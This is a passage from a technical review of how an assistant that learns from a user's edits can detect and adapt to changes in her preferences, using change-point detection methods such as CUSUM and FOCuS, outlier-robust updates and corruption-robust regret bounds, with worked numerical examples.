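Four changes in preferences hardly affected the two adaptive algorithms but made Interleaved Filtering about 100 times worse. But with fixed preferences, METASWIFT's regret was more than 20 times that of Interleaved Filtering, because it kept testing options after there was good reason to reject them. If most people rarely change their minds, an assistant using such a method would be worse for most of them.

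The benefit was smaller in Saha and Gupta's simulations, where DEX3.S only slightly outperformed REX3, a method with no guarantee for changing preferences. Each change in that test typically altered the winning probabilities by only about 0.05, so the test gives little evidence of how the methods compare when preferences reverse.

### What carries over to corrections

None of these dueling-bandit papers studies corrections, so the comparison has to rest on the two models. Much of the difficulty in dueling bandits is finding the right option to test. If the manager's new favourite is a style that the assistant has stopped offering, her choices between other styles may never reveal it. ANACONDA uses replays to solve this problem, and they cause much of its regret.

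A person who corrects a draft supplies the alternative to it herself. If her corrections are strictly α-informative, the assistant receives evidence about how to improve whenever it loses utility, so it doesn't need to show her bad drafts on purpose to check whether she now likes them. This advantage disappears if she starts sending mediocre drafts unedited, because her new preferences remain hidden, as they do when a dueling bandit never offers the best option.

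The impossibility proof doesn't carry over directly either. In the coactive model, differences in utility add up exactly, so if short is barely better than medium and medium is barely better than long, short can't be much better than long. The second construction also fails, because the middle of three ranked options can't be further from the best than the worst is. This removes Suk and Agarwal's obstacle, but it doesn't prove that a learner from corrections can ignore every harmless shift.

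Noise remains a problem in both models. The worse option sometimes wins a duel, and a correction sometimes makes a proposal worse, as about 10% of the inferred corrections did in the click study. Suppose one edit in ten were a mistake and the assistant treated each mistake as a shift in the manager's preferences. It would reset about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds. Even if the manager never changed her mind, these resets would raise the limit on the assistant's loss from 400 to about 12,650, not counting the harm from the mistakes themselves.

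## How quickly can a jump be detected from corrections?

A learner can detect a jump within a few dozen rounds if the person starts correcting much more often, but detection can take hundreds of rounds if the correction rate rises only slightly. Restarting helps only after the learner has detected the jump, so a longer delay makes a restart less useful.

Suppose for now that there are no outliers, so every edit reflects what the manager wants when she makes it.

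### Signals in a stream of corrections

Even when an assistant knows a manager's preferences well, she still edits some of its drafts to add a missing date or a detail that the features don't capture. Suppose she edits 10% of them. These edits are small, and their effects on length and tone roughly cancel out, so the average of her last ten correction vectors is close to zero. If she then switches to long, friendly emails, she edits more drafts, changes more in each one, and nearly always changes them in the same direction, which moves the average far from zero.

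In the idealised model, a single edit that contradicts the old preference vector reveals the jump. In practice, even sincere edits are less consistent, because a linear utility only approximates what a person wants. The assistant therefore needs a test that distinguishes a new pattern from ordinary variation.

### CUSUM

The classic test is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which Page proposed in 1954. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe it as a running log-likelihood ratio. Let $c_t$ be what the assistant observes in round $t$, such as whether the manager edited the draft. If $f_0$ gives the probability of each observation before the jump and $f_1$ its probability afterwards, the score $W_t$ starts at zero and follows

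$$Z_t = \ln \frac{f_1(c_t)}{f_0(c_t)}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

The test declares a jump when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the assistant is looking for a rise in the correction rate from 10% to 40%. An edited draft is four times as likely after the jump as before it, so it adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the score. An unedited draft is two thirds as likely, so it subtracts 0.41. With a threshold of 6.91, the following sequence triggers an alarm in round nine.

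| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Score | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.96 | 3.35 | 4.73 | 4.33 | 5.72 | 7.10 |

The reset at zero stops a long period when the user is satisfied from delaying detection. Without it, the score would fall by 0.23 per round on average before the jump and reach about −226 after 1,000 rounds. At the new correction rate, it would then need more than 700 rounds to return to zero. The reset also lets the assistant estimate that the jump happened just after the score was last at zero, so it knows roughly which edits to keep when it restarts.

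### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

A low threshold detects jumps quickly but causes more false alarms. In 1971 Lorden measured false alarms by γ, the average number of rounds until one occurs if nothing changes, and measured delay in the worst case over all change-points and earlier observations. He proved that, for large γ, the shortest possible average delay is about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{\text{KL}},$$

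and that CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which equals the average of $Z_t$ after the jump. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence: each round supplies KL units on average, and the test needs ln γ units before it can stop. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, the same limit holds if delay is averaged over the observations before the jump, so it does not depend on Lorden's pessimistic definition.

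For a rise from 10% to 40%,

$$\text{KL} = 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

With γ = 1,000 rounds, ln γ is 6.91 and the delay is about 22 rounds. For a rise from 10% to 15%, KL is about 0.012, so the delay is about 565 rounds.

These figures are too high for γ = 1,000, because the formula ignores terms that matter unless γ is very large. A standard approximation that keeps them, for a threshold $a$, is

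$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^a - a - 1}{\text{KL}_0}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{a + e^{-a} - 1}{\text{KL}},$$

where $\text{KL}_0$ is the divergence with the two distributions exchanged. Choosing $a$ so that γ is 1,000 gives:

| Correction rate | KL | Delay from ln γ / KL | Threshold for γ = 1,000 | Delay with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.31 | 22 | 5.45 | 14 |
| 10% to 15% | 0.012 | 565 | 2.68 | 143 |

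A threshold of 6.91 is therefore more cautious than necessary, especially for the small rise, where it would cause a false alarm only about once in 90,000 rounds. A simple counting rule confirms the figure for the large rise. The assistant keeps a score that rises by 3 for each edited draft and falls by 1 for each unedited one, but never below zero, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches 10. An exact calculation for this rule gives a false alarm every 950 rounds on average and a delay of 14 rounds. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ if the threshold is set to match γ precisely.

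Small changes take a long time to detect because the delay grows with the inverse square of their size. If the rise in the correction rate is half as large, the delay is roughly four times as long. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives a bound of this form for a change in an average and notes that no single bound covers all changes, however small.

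The number of false alarms has much less effect on the delay. Raising γ from 1,000 to 10,000 lengthens the delay in Lorden's formula by only a third, from 22 to 30 rounds. In the numerical example from the previous section, an assistant can lose at most 2 per round, so the longer delay adds at most about 15 to its loss per jump. With γ = 1,000, it would have about ten false alarms on average in 10,000 rounds, and ten unnecessary restarts would raise the limit on its total loss from 400 to about 1,330. With γ = 10,000, it would have only about one on average, and one unnecessary restart would raise the limit to 566. An assistant that restarts after every alarm should therefore usually use a large γ.

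A stricter guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to tell which of two observations is more recent. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess, so it is right half the time. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each right answer and by 0.54 after each wrong one. If an alarm is raised when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%. Thirteen right answers in a row are enough to reach 100. The method gives no general guarantee about delay, since a change may be too small to distinguish from none. In robotics tests, it detected gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method.

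### Using the direction of the edits

The correction rate alone wastes information. Suppose that before the jump the manager's edits lengthen and shorten drafts equally often, and that afterwards 90% of them lengthen drafts. Each edit after the jump then supplies an extra

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

units of evidence on average. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this increases KL from 0.012 to 0.067 per round, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 100 rounds instead of 565. For a rise to 40%, the delay falls from 22 rounds to 15.

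Detection can be almost immediate with enough measurements. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies CUSUM to the text a language model produces, with 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). It estimates a KL of 3.5 per token, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. But an assistant that learns from edits gets no such evidence in most rounds, because the manager doesn't edit most drafts.

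### When the size of the jump is unknown

To use CUSUM, the assistant must specify the correction rate it expects after the jump. If it specifies 40%, the CUSUM score rises on average only if the true rate is above 23%. If the rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the score still tends to fall, and an alarm depends on a chance run of corrections. Designing the test for a small jump makes it slower to detect large ones. With a threshold of 6.91, a test designed for 15% takes about 54 rounds to detect a jump to 40%.

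FOCuS, the method that Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, developed, solves this problem by running CUSUM for every possible size of change at once. They designed it for changes in an average. Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead (2023), in *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning*, adapt it to yes-or-no observations, such as whether the manager edited a draft. For each possible change-point, the assistant counts the edited drafts since then, $k$, and the unedited ones, $m$. The evidence for a jump from the old rate $\theta_0$ to a new rate $\theta$ is

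$$k \ln \frac{\theta}{\theta_0} + m \ln \frac{1-\theta}{1-\theta_0}.$$

Each possible change-point gives a curve over all values of $\theta$, and FOCuS raises an alarm when any curve reaches the threshold.

After $n$ rounds there are $n$ possible change-points, but the method can delete most of their curves. Each new observation changes all existing curves by the same amount at any given $\theta$, so a curve that lies below the others everywhere will stay below them and can be deleted. On average only about ln $n$ curves remain, or about 14 after a million rounds. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward and Eckley, 2023) shows that the same deletions work for many other distributions with one parameter. An assistant could use one of these distributions to monitor the number of words the manager changes.

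Romano, Eckley and colleagues compared FOCuS with ten copies of CUSUM, each designed for a different size of change. When the true change matched one of the ten sizes, the copies detected it slightly faster because they could use a lower threshold. For other sizes, FOCuS could be substantially faster. With twenty copies, the differences were small. An assistant could get most of the benefit of FOCuS by running a few CUSUM scores at once.

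The old correction rate may also be unknown, particularly for a new user. A version of FOCuS estimates it from all the data before each possible change-point. In simulations, this version did much better than one that used a fixed estimate from a short training period.

### A belief about the time since the last change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, don't require a threshold. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of rounds since the last change. It also needs a hazard rate, the assumed probability $H$ of a change in any round. After each observation, the method takes these steps:

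1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the observation was, using only the data since the supposed change.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by this number and by $1 - H$, and increases the run length by one.
3. It repeats the multiplication with $H$ in place of $1 - H$, and gives the sum over all run lengths to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

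Suppose the manager has edited 10 of the last 100 drafts and then edits several in a row. Let $H$ be 0.001, and suppose the assistant initially considers all correction rates equally likely after a change. If it compares only two explanations, no change or a change just before the first new edit, the probability of a change is about 14% after three edits, 49% after four and 85% after five. CUSUM with a threshold of 6.91 also needs five edits in a row to signal a change if it starts from zero.

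The assistant can make a separate estimate for each run length and average them, weighted by the probability of each run length, without deciding whether a jump has happened. Its drafts then change gradually as the evidence builds up. But the method does not directly limit false alarms, and its results depend on the assumed hazard rate. It also treats preferences before and after a change as unrelated, so the assistant loses useful information if only one detail has changed. The number of run lengths grows with every round, though Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely ones, which keeps the average computation per round roughly constant.

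### Detectors for large shifts, tracking for small ones

If the correction rate rises from 10% to 40%, an assistant that detects this within 14 to 22 rounds can restart before the manager has rewritten many drafts. If the rate rises only to 15%, she makes just one extra edit in every 20 drafts, so a restart helps less. An optimally tuned CUSUM takes 143 rounds to detect this smaller rise, and she makes about 21 edits in that time. A learner with a fixed step size or discounting uses each edit immediately and may have adapted before CUSUM raises an alarm.

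Detectors therefore suit large shifts, and continuous tracking suits small ones. An assistant can combine them by making ordinary updates after every edit and restarting only on strong evidence of a large jump. *SPRInG* (2026), which presents a method for personalising language models over time, argues that users' preferences drift gradually rather than shifting at discrete points. If that is right, tracking matters more than detection in practice.

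### Silence and contexts that have not come up

A manager who dislikes the new drafts may stop correcting them and instead write her own emails or send mediocre drafts unedited. A CUSUM score that rises when edits become more frequent then stays at zero. A second score could rise when edits become less frequent, but with a normal correction rate of 10%, it gains only 0.105 units of evidence per draft even if corrections stop completely, and takes 66 drafts to reach 6.91. The alarm would also be ambiguous, because the correction rate also falls when the assistant improves.

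A jump may also affect only some contexts. Suppose the manager changes her mind about replies to complaints, which make up 5% of her emails, and starts correcting 40% of those replies instead of 10%. Her overall correction rate rises only to 11.5%, and by Lorden's formula a detector that monitors all emails together needs about 5,800 rounds. One that monitors complaints separately needs 22 complaints, or about 440 rounds. With 20 equally common kinds of email, each with its own detector that raises one false alarm per 1,000 emails of that kind, the overall rate would still be one false alarm per 1,000 emails. But the assistant has to divide the emails into useful categories beforehand, and no method can detect a change that affects only complaints before the next complaint arrives.

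### How the learner affects its own evidence

The standard theory assumes that the correction rate is constant before the jump and constant again afterwards, but learning changes the rate in both periods. The rate falls as the assistant learns, so an early estimate of the normal rate will be too high and will hide later rises. A new version of the underlying language model can instead increase the number of edits even though the manager's preferences have not changed.

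After a real jump, the assistant's updates can remove the evidence before the detector has collected enough of it. A missed alarm does little harm if the assistant recovers fully after six edits, but partial recovery is a bigger problem. If the updates reduce the correction rate from 40% to 15% and then stall, each further round supplies 0.012 units of evidence if the detector is tuned to 15%, instead of 0.31. If the detector is tuned to 40%, its score falls on average at a 15% correction rate.

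One solution is to calculate the probability of each edit given the draft the assistant proposed. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Lai extended Lorden's lower bound to dependent observations in 1998, under conditions that include the average log-likelihood ratio converging to a positive value. An assistant that keeps adapting may violate this condition, because this average can shrink towards zero as the drafts improve.

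The learner's choices also determine what the person can react to. *PREFER* (2026) tests two versions of a system that selects evidence from reviews for a personalised summary and learns from the user's feedback. In a simulation, the user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of the reviews to another. Both versions lagged behind the change because feedback came only after each summary. The version that chose evidence partly at random shifted its weight to the new aspect, while the other recovered less well, apparently because its early choices had fixed what it showed. This effect should be weaker for corrections, because the person supplies the alternative herself.

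### Recent systems that respond to changed preferences

Some recent systems for personalising language models respond to changes without a change-point test. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, train one tutor that explains and another that asks questions. After each student reply, a classifier reads the dialogue and chooses between the two tutors. A language model simulates the students, who complain or lose interest when the tutor uses the wrong style.

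In one experiment, each student's preference reversed at a random point in the lesson. Over 1,000 dialogues, the system matched the new preference at its first opportunity in 39.8% and never matched it in 33.8%. Lessons had eight tutor turns, and the reversal could come as late as the seventh, so some dialogues left only one chance to adapt. In comparisons judged by a model, the system scored 61% and 68% against the two fixed tutors, with ties counted as half a win. These results don't include a false-alarm rate comparable to γ, so they can't be compared directly with CUSUM's.

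*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) asks a language model whether the user's feedback indicates a change in a stated preference and tells it to look for phrases such as "changed my mind about". This can detect a jump in a single round if the user mentions it. But the manager usually returns an edited email without comment, so the model has no such phrase to find.

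## Why do outlier-robust updates throw away real changes?

After a person's preferences change abruptly, their sincere corrections all lie far from what the learner expects, so outlier-robust updates limit the influence of those corrections as if they were mistakes. Some of these updates only slow the learner down, while others can keep it at the old preferences indefinitely.

### What one wild correction does

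Suppose the assistant estimates a single number, the email length the manager wants. She wants about 100 words. For simplicity, assume she edits every draft to the length she wants that day, which varies with a standard deviation of 10 words. Let 0 stand for 100 words and one unit for 10 words, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

If $m_t$ is the assistant's estimate and $y_t$ is the length of the edited email, the ordinary update with a step size of 0.1 is

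$$m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.1\, e_t, \qquad e_t = y_t - m_t.$$

One day the manager accidentally pastes a report into a reply and sends 1,100 words. On this scale $y_t$ is 100. This one mistake moves the estimate from 0 to 10, so the next draft has 200 words. Each later edit closes a tenth of the gap, so the assistant needs about 22 more edits to get within 10 words of what she wants. If 1% of her edits were mistakes of this size, the estimate would be 10 words too high on average, however long the assistant kept learning.

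This update is a form of stochastic gradient descent, and Feng, Xu and Mannor (2017) warn in *Outlier Robust Online Learning* that stochastic gradient descent cannot handle outliers in a stream of data. Designers have good reason to limit the influence of a single correction, especially when a program infers corrections from clicks and one correction in ten makes the result worse.

### Clipping, capped losses and rejection

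Robust versions of the update replace the distance $e_t$ with a function of it, $\psi(e_t)$, which determines how much influence a correction has:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.1\, \psi(e_t).$$

Clipping, which comes from Huber's work in the 1960s, treats every distance greater than $k$ as if it were $k$:

$$\psi(e) = \max(-k, \min(k, e)).$$

Tukey's biweight goes further. Its influence rises at first, then falls back to zero at a cutoff $c$:

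$$\psi(e) = e \left( 1 - (e/c)^2 \right)^2 \text{ for } |e| \le c, \qquad \psi(e) = 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Statisticians call such a function redescending. The matching loss is flat beyond the cutoff, so how far a correction lies past that point makes no difference.

Outright rejection uses $\psi(e) = e$ up to a threshold and zero beyond it. A squared loss with a cap has the same slope at every distance except the threshold itself, so it leads to the same update. (Change-point methods apply capped costs to whole stretches of history, where they work differently.)

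The table shows how far one correction moves the estimate under each rule. The biweight's cutoff is 4.685 standard deviations, a common choice.

| Distance of the correction | Ordinary | Clipping at 2 | Biweight | Rejection beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

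All three robust rules handle the pasted report well. With clipping, the report adds two words to the next draft, and with the other two rules it has no effect.

### When the manager wants emails twice as long

Now suppose the manager decides that she wants 200 words from now on. The true value jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there.

With the ordinary update, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round, so the estimate comes within 1 of the new value in about 22 rounds. With clipping at 2, the estimate moves by 0.2 per round for 40 rounds, until the gap is down to 2, and then takes another 7 rounds to come within 1. The total is about 47 rounds, or about 49 with noise.

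Clipping therefore roughly doubles the recovery time. The same number, 0.2, limits both the damage from one mistake and how fast the assistant can follow a real change. Raising the clipping level speeds up recovery but increases the damage from a mistake.

With rejection beyond 3, the estimate almost never moves. The rule accepts an edit only if noise brings the email at least seven standard deviations below its new average length, which happens about once in 780 billion rounds. Even then, the estimate moves by at most 0.3. The biweight needs the email to be about 5.3 standard deviations below that average, which happens about once in 19 million rounds. In practice, the assistant keeps writing 100-word drafts and the manager keeps doubling them. Her edits are consistent with one another, but the rule tests each one separately and discards it. Dynamic regret then grows in proportion to the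 number of rounds.

The rejecting rule recovers faster from smaller jumps. After a jump of 5, it at first accepts about one edit in 44. Each accepted edit moves the estimate closer and makes the next acceptance more likely, so recovery takes roughly 120 rounds, compared with 16 for the ordinary update. After a jump of 6, the first acceptance alone takes about 740 rounds on average. Recovery time rises steeply with the size of the change, so the rule misses the largest changes, which matter most to the manager.

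The same rule that rejects a sudden jump can track a change of the same size if it happens gradually. If the manager's preferred length rises by 0.01 per round, or a tenth of a word per email, it also reaches 10 after 1,000 rounds. The estimate lags by only about 0.1, and the rule accepts more than 99% of her edits.

Both histories have a path length of 10, so a limit on path length cannot justify rejection, but a cap on drift per round can. If the preferred length never moves by more than 0.01 between emails, an edit 10 units away must be mostly error, and the assistant should ignore it. Rejection therefore assumes a per-round cap, even if the designer doesn't state one. In this example, the rule can keep up with drift of up to about 0.145 per round. If faster drift continues, the gap widens until the rule rejects nearly everything.

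An assistant could instead adjust the threshold to the noise it observes. If it estimates the noise only from accepted edits, the problem remains, because it never accepts the edits that would raise the threshold. Suppose it uses all edits and moves its variance estimate a tenth of the way toward each new squared error. After the jump to 10, two edits raise the threshold above 10, and the assistant starts learning again. But the pasted report would raise the threshold to about 95 and keep it above 10 for more than 40 rounds, leaving the assistant open to further mistakes.

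### A median over the whole history

The method of Feng and colleagues limits influence by direction instead of distance. It divides the data into small batches, computes a robust estimate $\theta_t$ from each, and follows the geometric median of these estimates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The update is

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \frac{2}{ct} \cdot \frac{\theta_t - m_t}{\lVert \theta_t - m_t \rVert},$$

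where $c$ is a constant. The fraction on the right has length 1, so in any given round a batch that is far away moves the estimate no further than one that is close.

Feng and colleagues prove that if the better batches make up more than half of the total, the final error depends only on them, no matter how bad the others are. This is a strong guarantee for a fixed target, and a median that follows the majority of the history is a sensible way to get it.

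After a change of mind, though, the majority of the history is out of date. If the manager changed her preferences after 1,000 batches, the median of the whole history would stay close to the old ones until roughly another 1,000 batches had arrived. The shrinking steps add their own delay. In the $n$ batches after a shift at batch $s$, the estimate can travel a distance of at most about

$$\frac{2}{c} \ln\left(1 + \frac{n}{s}\right).$$

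The time needed to move the estimate a given distance is thus proportional to the length of the earlier history, so an assistant with ten times as much history needs ten times as long. The estimate can always reach the new value eventually, because the logarithm has no upper limit.

### Regret bounds that allow for bad corrections

In inverse linear optimisation, a learner watches an expert choose from a menu. Several results in this setting allow some of the expert's choices to be bad, but all of them assume a single preference vector $w^*$ for the whole history, so they do not model a person who changes her mind. They also define corruption (bad feedback) and regret in different ways.

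Sakaue and colleagues measure corruption by $\Delta_T$, the total utility by which the expert's choices fall short of the best ones. Their learner runs about $\log T$ copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates and doesn't need $\Delta_T$ as an input. The bound on regret grows only with the square root of $\Delta_T$, so average regret still shrinks towards zero when every choice is slightly imperfect and $\Delta_T$ grows in proportion to $T$.

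*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) instead counts the rounds in which the choice is not the best one. Cai and colleagues add up how strongly the feedback points away from $w^*$. Let $v_t$ be the correction vector scaled to length 1. A round adds to their corruption total only when $(w^* - w_t) \cdot v_t$ is negative, and their regret leaves out those rounds.

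| Source | What counts as corruption | Regret relative to | Limit on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues | Utility lost by the expert's choices, $\Delta_T$ | The expert's actual choices | Order $d \log T + \sqrt{\Delta_T\, d \log T}$ |
| Oki and Sakaue | Number of rounds with a choice that isn't the best, $C$ | The expert's actual choices | Order $(C+1)\, d \log d$ |
| Cai and colleagues | Total strength of misleading feedback, at most $C$ | The expert's actual choices, in rounds without misleading feedback | $28d + 12C$ |

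Suppose these learners serve the manager from the earlier email example, who reverses her preferences from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.8, −0.6) and then rewrites every short, formal draft as a long, friendly one. None of the three papers considers such a shift, so what follows is my inference from their definitions and proofs.

If $w^*$ is her old vector, each rewritten email is 2.8 worse than the best one, so $\Delta_T$ and Oki and Sakaue's $C$ both grow in proportion to the number of rounds since the shift. The regret bound that uses the count $C$ soon exceeds the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

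Regret is also misleading here. An assistant that keeps proposing short, formal emails scores 2.8 higher than the manager's own choices under her old preferences, so its regret falls by 2.8 each time she rejects its draft. The longer it ignores her, the more easily it satisfies any upper bound on regret, while an assistant that adapts gains no such advantage. Oki and Sakaue mention a second definition that compares proposals with the best choices under $w^*$. Under that definition, only the assistant that adapts incurs regret, as in the earlier four-round example.

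Under Cai and colleagues' definition, by contrast, her rewrites count as misleading feedback once the estimate starts to move from the old vector towards the new one, and the regret no longer includes those rounds.

### Using the new preferences as the benchmark

The theorem of Sakaue and colleagues holds for any vector and any choices, so $w^*$ can also be the manager's new vector. The corruption then comes from the old choices. If she reverses her preferences after $s$ rounds, each earlier email is 2.8 worse than the best by her new standards, so $\Delta_T$ is at most $2.8s$. Provided that she always picked the best email by the standards she held at the time, the total loss after the reversal is at most of order

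$$d \log T + \sqrt{s\, d \log T}.$$

This does guarantee recovery. As with the perceptron, a hundred times as much history raises the limit roughly tenfold. Whether the theorem's result is useful or misleading therefore depends on which vector serves as the benchmark.

For Cai and colleagues' learner, the bound can also apply to the new vector, but only if the learner was given a high enough corruption limit, $C$, in advance. This protection slows the learner because, if the preference vector has a length of at most 1, no correction can move the estimate by more than $1/(3C)$. Moving the estimate by a distance of 1 therefore takes at least 30 corrections with a limit of 10, and at least 3,000 with a limit of 1,000. With two features and no allowance for corruption, the minimum is 7. If the limit is too low, the learner may use up the total movement available to it and never recover, as in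 the earlier guessing game.

(Cai and colleagues leave open whether a learner can reach a bound of the same order without knowing a limit on corruption. They note that halving the usual step sizes protects against a total corruption proportional to $d$ without any such knowledge.)

### Restarting after a contradiction

Oki and Sakaue's learner should handle a shift much better than their bound implies, because it starts over when it finds a contradiction. It works for menus with a certain exchange property, such as when a manager chooses four points for a status email from whichever of ten are relevant that day.

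If she includes the deadline and leaves out the budget when she could have swapped them, the learner records that she values the deadline more. It does the same for every other possible swap, then bases its next proposal on a ranking that agrees with all the recorded comparisons. If one preference vector explains all her choices and no two points are worth the same, the comparisons can't form a cycle, such as deadline above budget above deadline. A cycle therefore proves that at least one choice was not the best under that vector. When a cycle appears, the learner deletes all the comparisons and starts again.

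The algorithm can make only a limited number of wrong proposals between restarts. It uses the centre of gravity of all value assignments that fit the recorded comparisons, and each wrong proposal removes at least $1/e$ of the remaining volume. As long as the comparisons contain no cycle, at least one of the $d!$ possible rankings remains, so the volume can shrink only so far. For ten points, this allows about 33 wrong proposals.

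The argument doesn't depend on the contradiction coming from an error. If the manager changes her mind $S$ times and makes $C$ mistakes, there are at most $S + C$ restarts, because each one needs at least one change or mistake since the previous restart. With ten points, this gives a bound of about $33(S + C + 1)$ wrong proposals, each judged by what she chose that day. Oki and Sakaue don't state this bound, but it follows from their proof, and it shows that a corruption-robust learner does not have to ignore real changes.

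This learner makes the opposite error from the rejecting rule. One careless choice that contradicts an earlier one can make it restart and lose everything it has learned. If 10% of her choices were mistakes, it might restart too often to ever finish learning. It also assumes that her choices are otherwise the best possible, so partial corrections could cause restarts even when her preferences stay the same.

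### Physical corrections that a robot cannot explain

A related problem arises when a person pushes a robot for a reason that the robot's model leaves out. In work from 2018 and 2020, Bobu, Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan had a robot learn less from physical corrections that its model could not explain. Suppose the model includes only the height of the robot's arm and the tilt of the cup it carries, and somebody pushes the arm away from an open laptop. If the robot fits the push to those two features, it may infer that the person wants the arm higher. Learning less from the push avoids this mistake.

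Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the usual model, in which people are more likely to show a motion $\xi$ the more reward it earns. With an added confidence factor $\beta$, it is

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left( \beta\, \theta \cdot \phi(\xi) \right),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along the motion and $\theta$ holds their weights. If $\beta$ is large, the push says a lot about the weights. If it is zero, all weights explain the push equally well and the robot learns nothing from it.

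Whether such a rule discards a change of mind depends on how the robot sets $\beta$. The manager's sudden switch to long, friendly emails is surprising given her old weights, but other weights explain it perfectly. A rule that checks whether any weights could explain a correction would accept the switch, while a rule that compares the correction only with the current estimate would discount it. If she instead started to want bullet points, and the assistant had no feature for them, both rules would discount her edits. Repeating them would not help until the assistant had such a feature.

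Mehta and Losey remove the need for preset features. They train several neural networks to give the person's corrected motion a higher reward than slightly altered versions of it. The networks can also take useful features as inputs if they are available. They report that this approach learned tasks more accurately than earlier methods in simulations and a user study, particularly when the person's objective was new or unexpected.

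A robot with a flexible model is less likely to discount a sincere correction, but it can also mistake an accidental push for one, so it still has to tell the two apart.

### A tracker trained on gradual change

A learner designed for slow change doesn't have to get stuck after a sudden one. Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, present AURA, which adapts a neural network to changing data. It summarises the adjustable parameters in a much shorter vector $z$, of 256 or 500 numbers in the main image tests, and tracks that vector with an extended Kalman filter. The filter keeps an estimate of $z$ and of its own uncertainty. After each labelled example, it applies

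$$\hat{z}_t = \hat{z}_{t|t-1} + K_t \left( y_t - \hat{y}_t \right).$$

Here $\hat{z}_{t|t-1}$ is the estimate before the new example, $y_t$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}_t$ is the network's prediction. The gain $K_t$ acts as the step size. The system learns how $z$ tends to move, and how to turn it back into network parameters, by training on sequences of changing data.

The email-length example shows why such a filter can recover. A basic Kalman filter has a gain, or step size, of 0.1 if it is set up for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and random changes of about 0.105 per round. Under those settings, a jump of 10 is 95 standard deviations away and practically impossible. Yet the filter moves by a tenth of the gap each round and comes within 1 of the new value in 22 rounds, because its gain does not fall when an observation is far from its prediction. AURA's gain also depends on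 how sensitive the prediction is to $z$. This sensitivity can be low when the network is confident, so a confident network may respond slowly to labels that contradict its predictions.

Gerson and colleagues tested AURA on images whose distortions, such as noise and blur, changed gradually over 1,000 steps. At each step it received the correct labels for 5 to 15 of 100 images. With five labels, its error on distorted handwritten digits was 2.8%, compared with 7.5% for ordinary gradient descent and 47.9% without adaptation. On a harder set with 100 kinds of object, the errors were 29.5% for AURA, 37.9% for gradient descent and 37.4% without adaptation.

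In a separate test with simulated wireless receivers, labels arrived at different intervals while the signal conditions kept changing. With six labels in every frame, AURA got 0.07% of bits wrong. With six labels in every fifth frame, it got 4.5% wrong, compared with 22% for a Kalman-type method that tracked all the parameters directly. In the second case, AURA had to catch up with several frames of change at once, though the changes were still gradual.

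Neither test included an abrupt shift, so they don't show how quickly AURA would recover from one. We expect it to recover because of how the filter works, as in the email-length example.

Image labels are also easier to learn from than a manager's edits. The labels in these tests were correct, so the tests don't show whether AURA can tell a surprising but correct label from a mistake. A filter that moves towards every surprising observation would also move towards the manager's pasted report.

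## Can waiting for repetition separate a change of mind from a bad correction?

Waiting for repetition can separate a change of mind from a bad correction if bad corrections are isolated, because only a change of mind then keeps producing similar edits. When slips are rare and independent, three to five similar edits in a row are strong evidence of a real change. But bad corrections also repeat if they come in bursts, such as when a colleague uses the manager's account for a week. An assistant that waits long enough to ignore the colleague will be just as slow to follow the manager's real changes of mind.

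### Three in a row

Under the simplest rule, the learner ignores surprising corrections until $k$ in a row agree, then adopts the preferences they share. Suppose the manager edits every draft and each edit independently has a 5% chance of being an outlier. The chance that three given edits are all outliers is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, so a run of three occurs about once in 8,420 edits. False alarms are rarer because the three edits must also agree, and outliers such as a pasted report and a joke seldom look alike.

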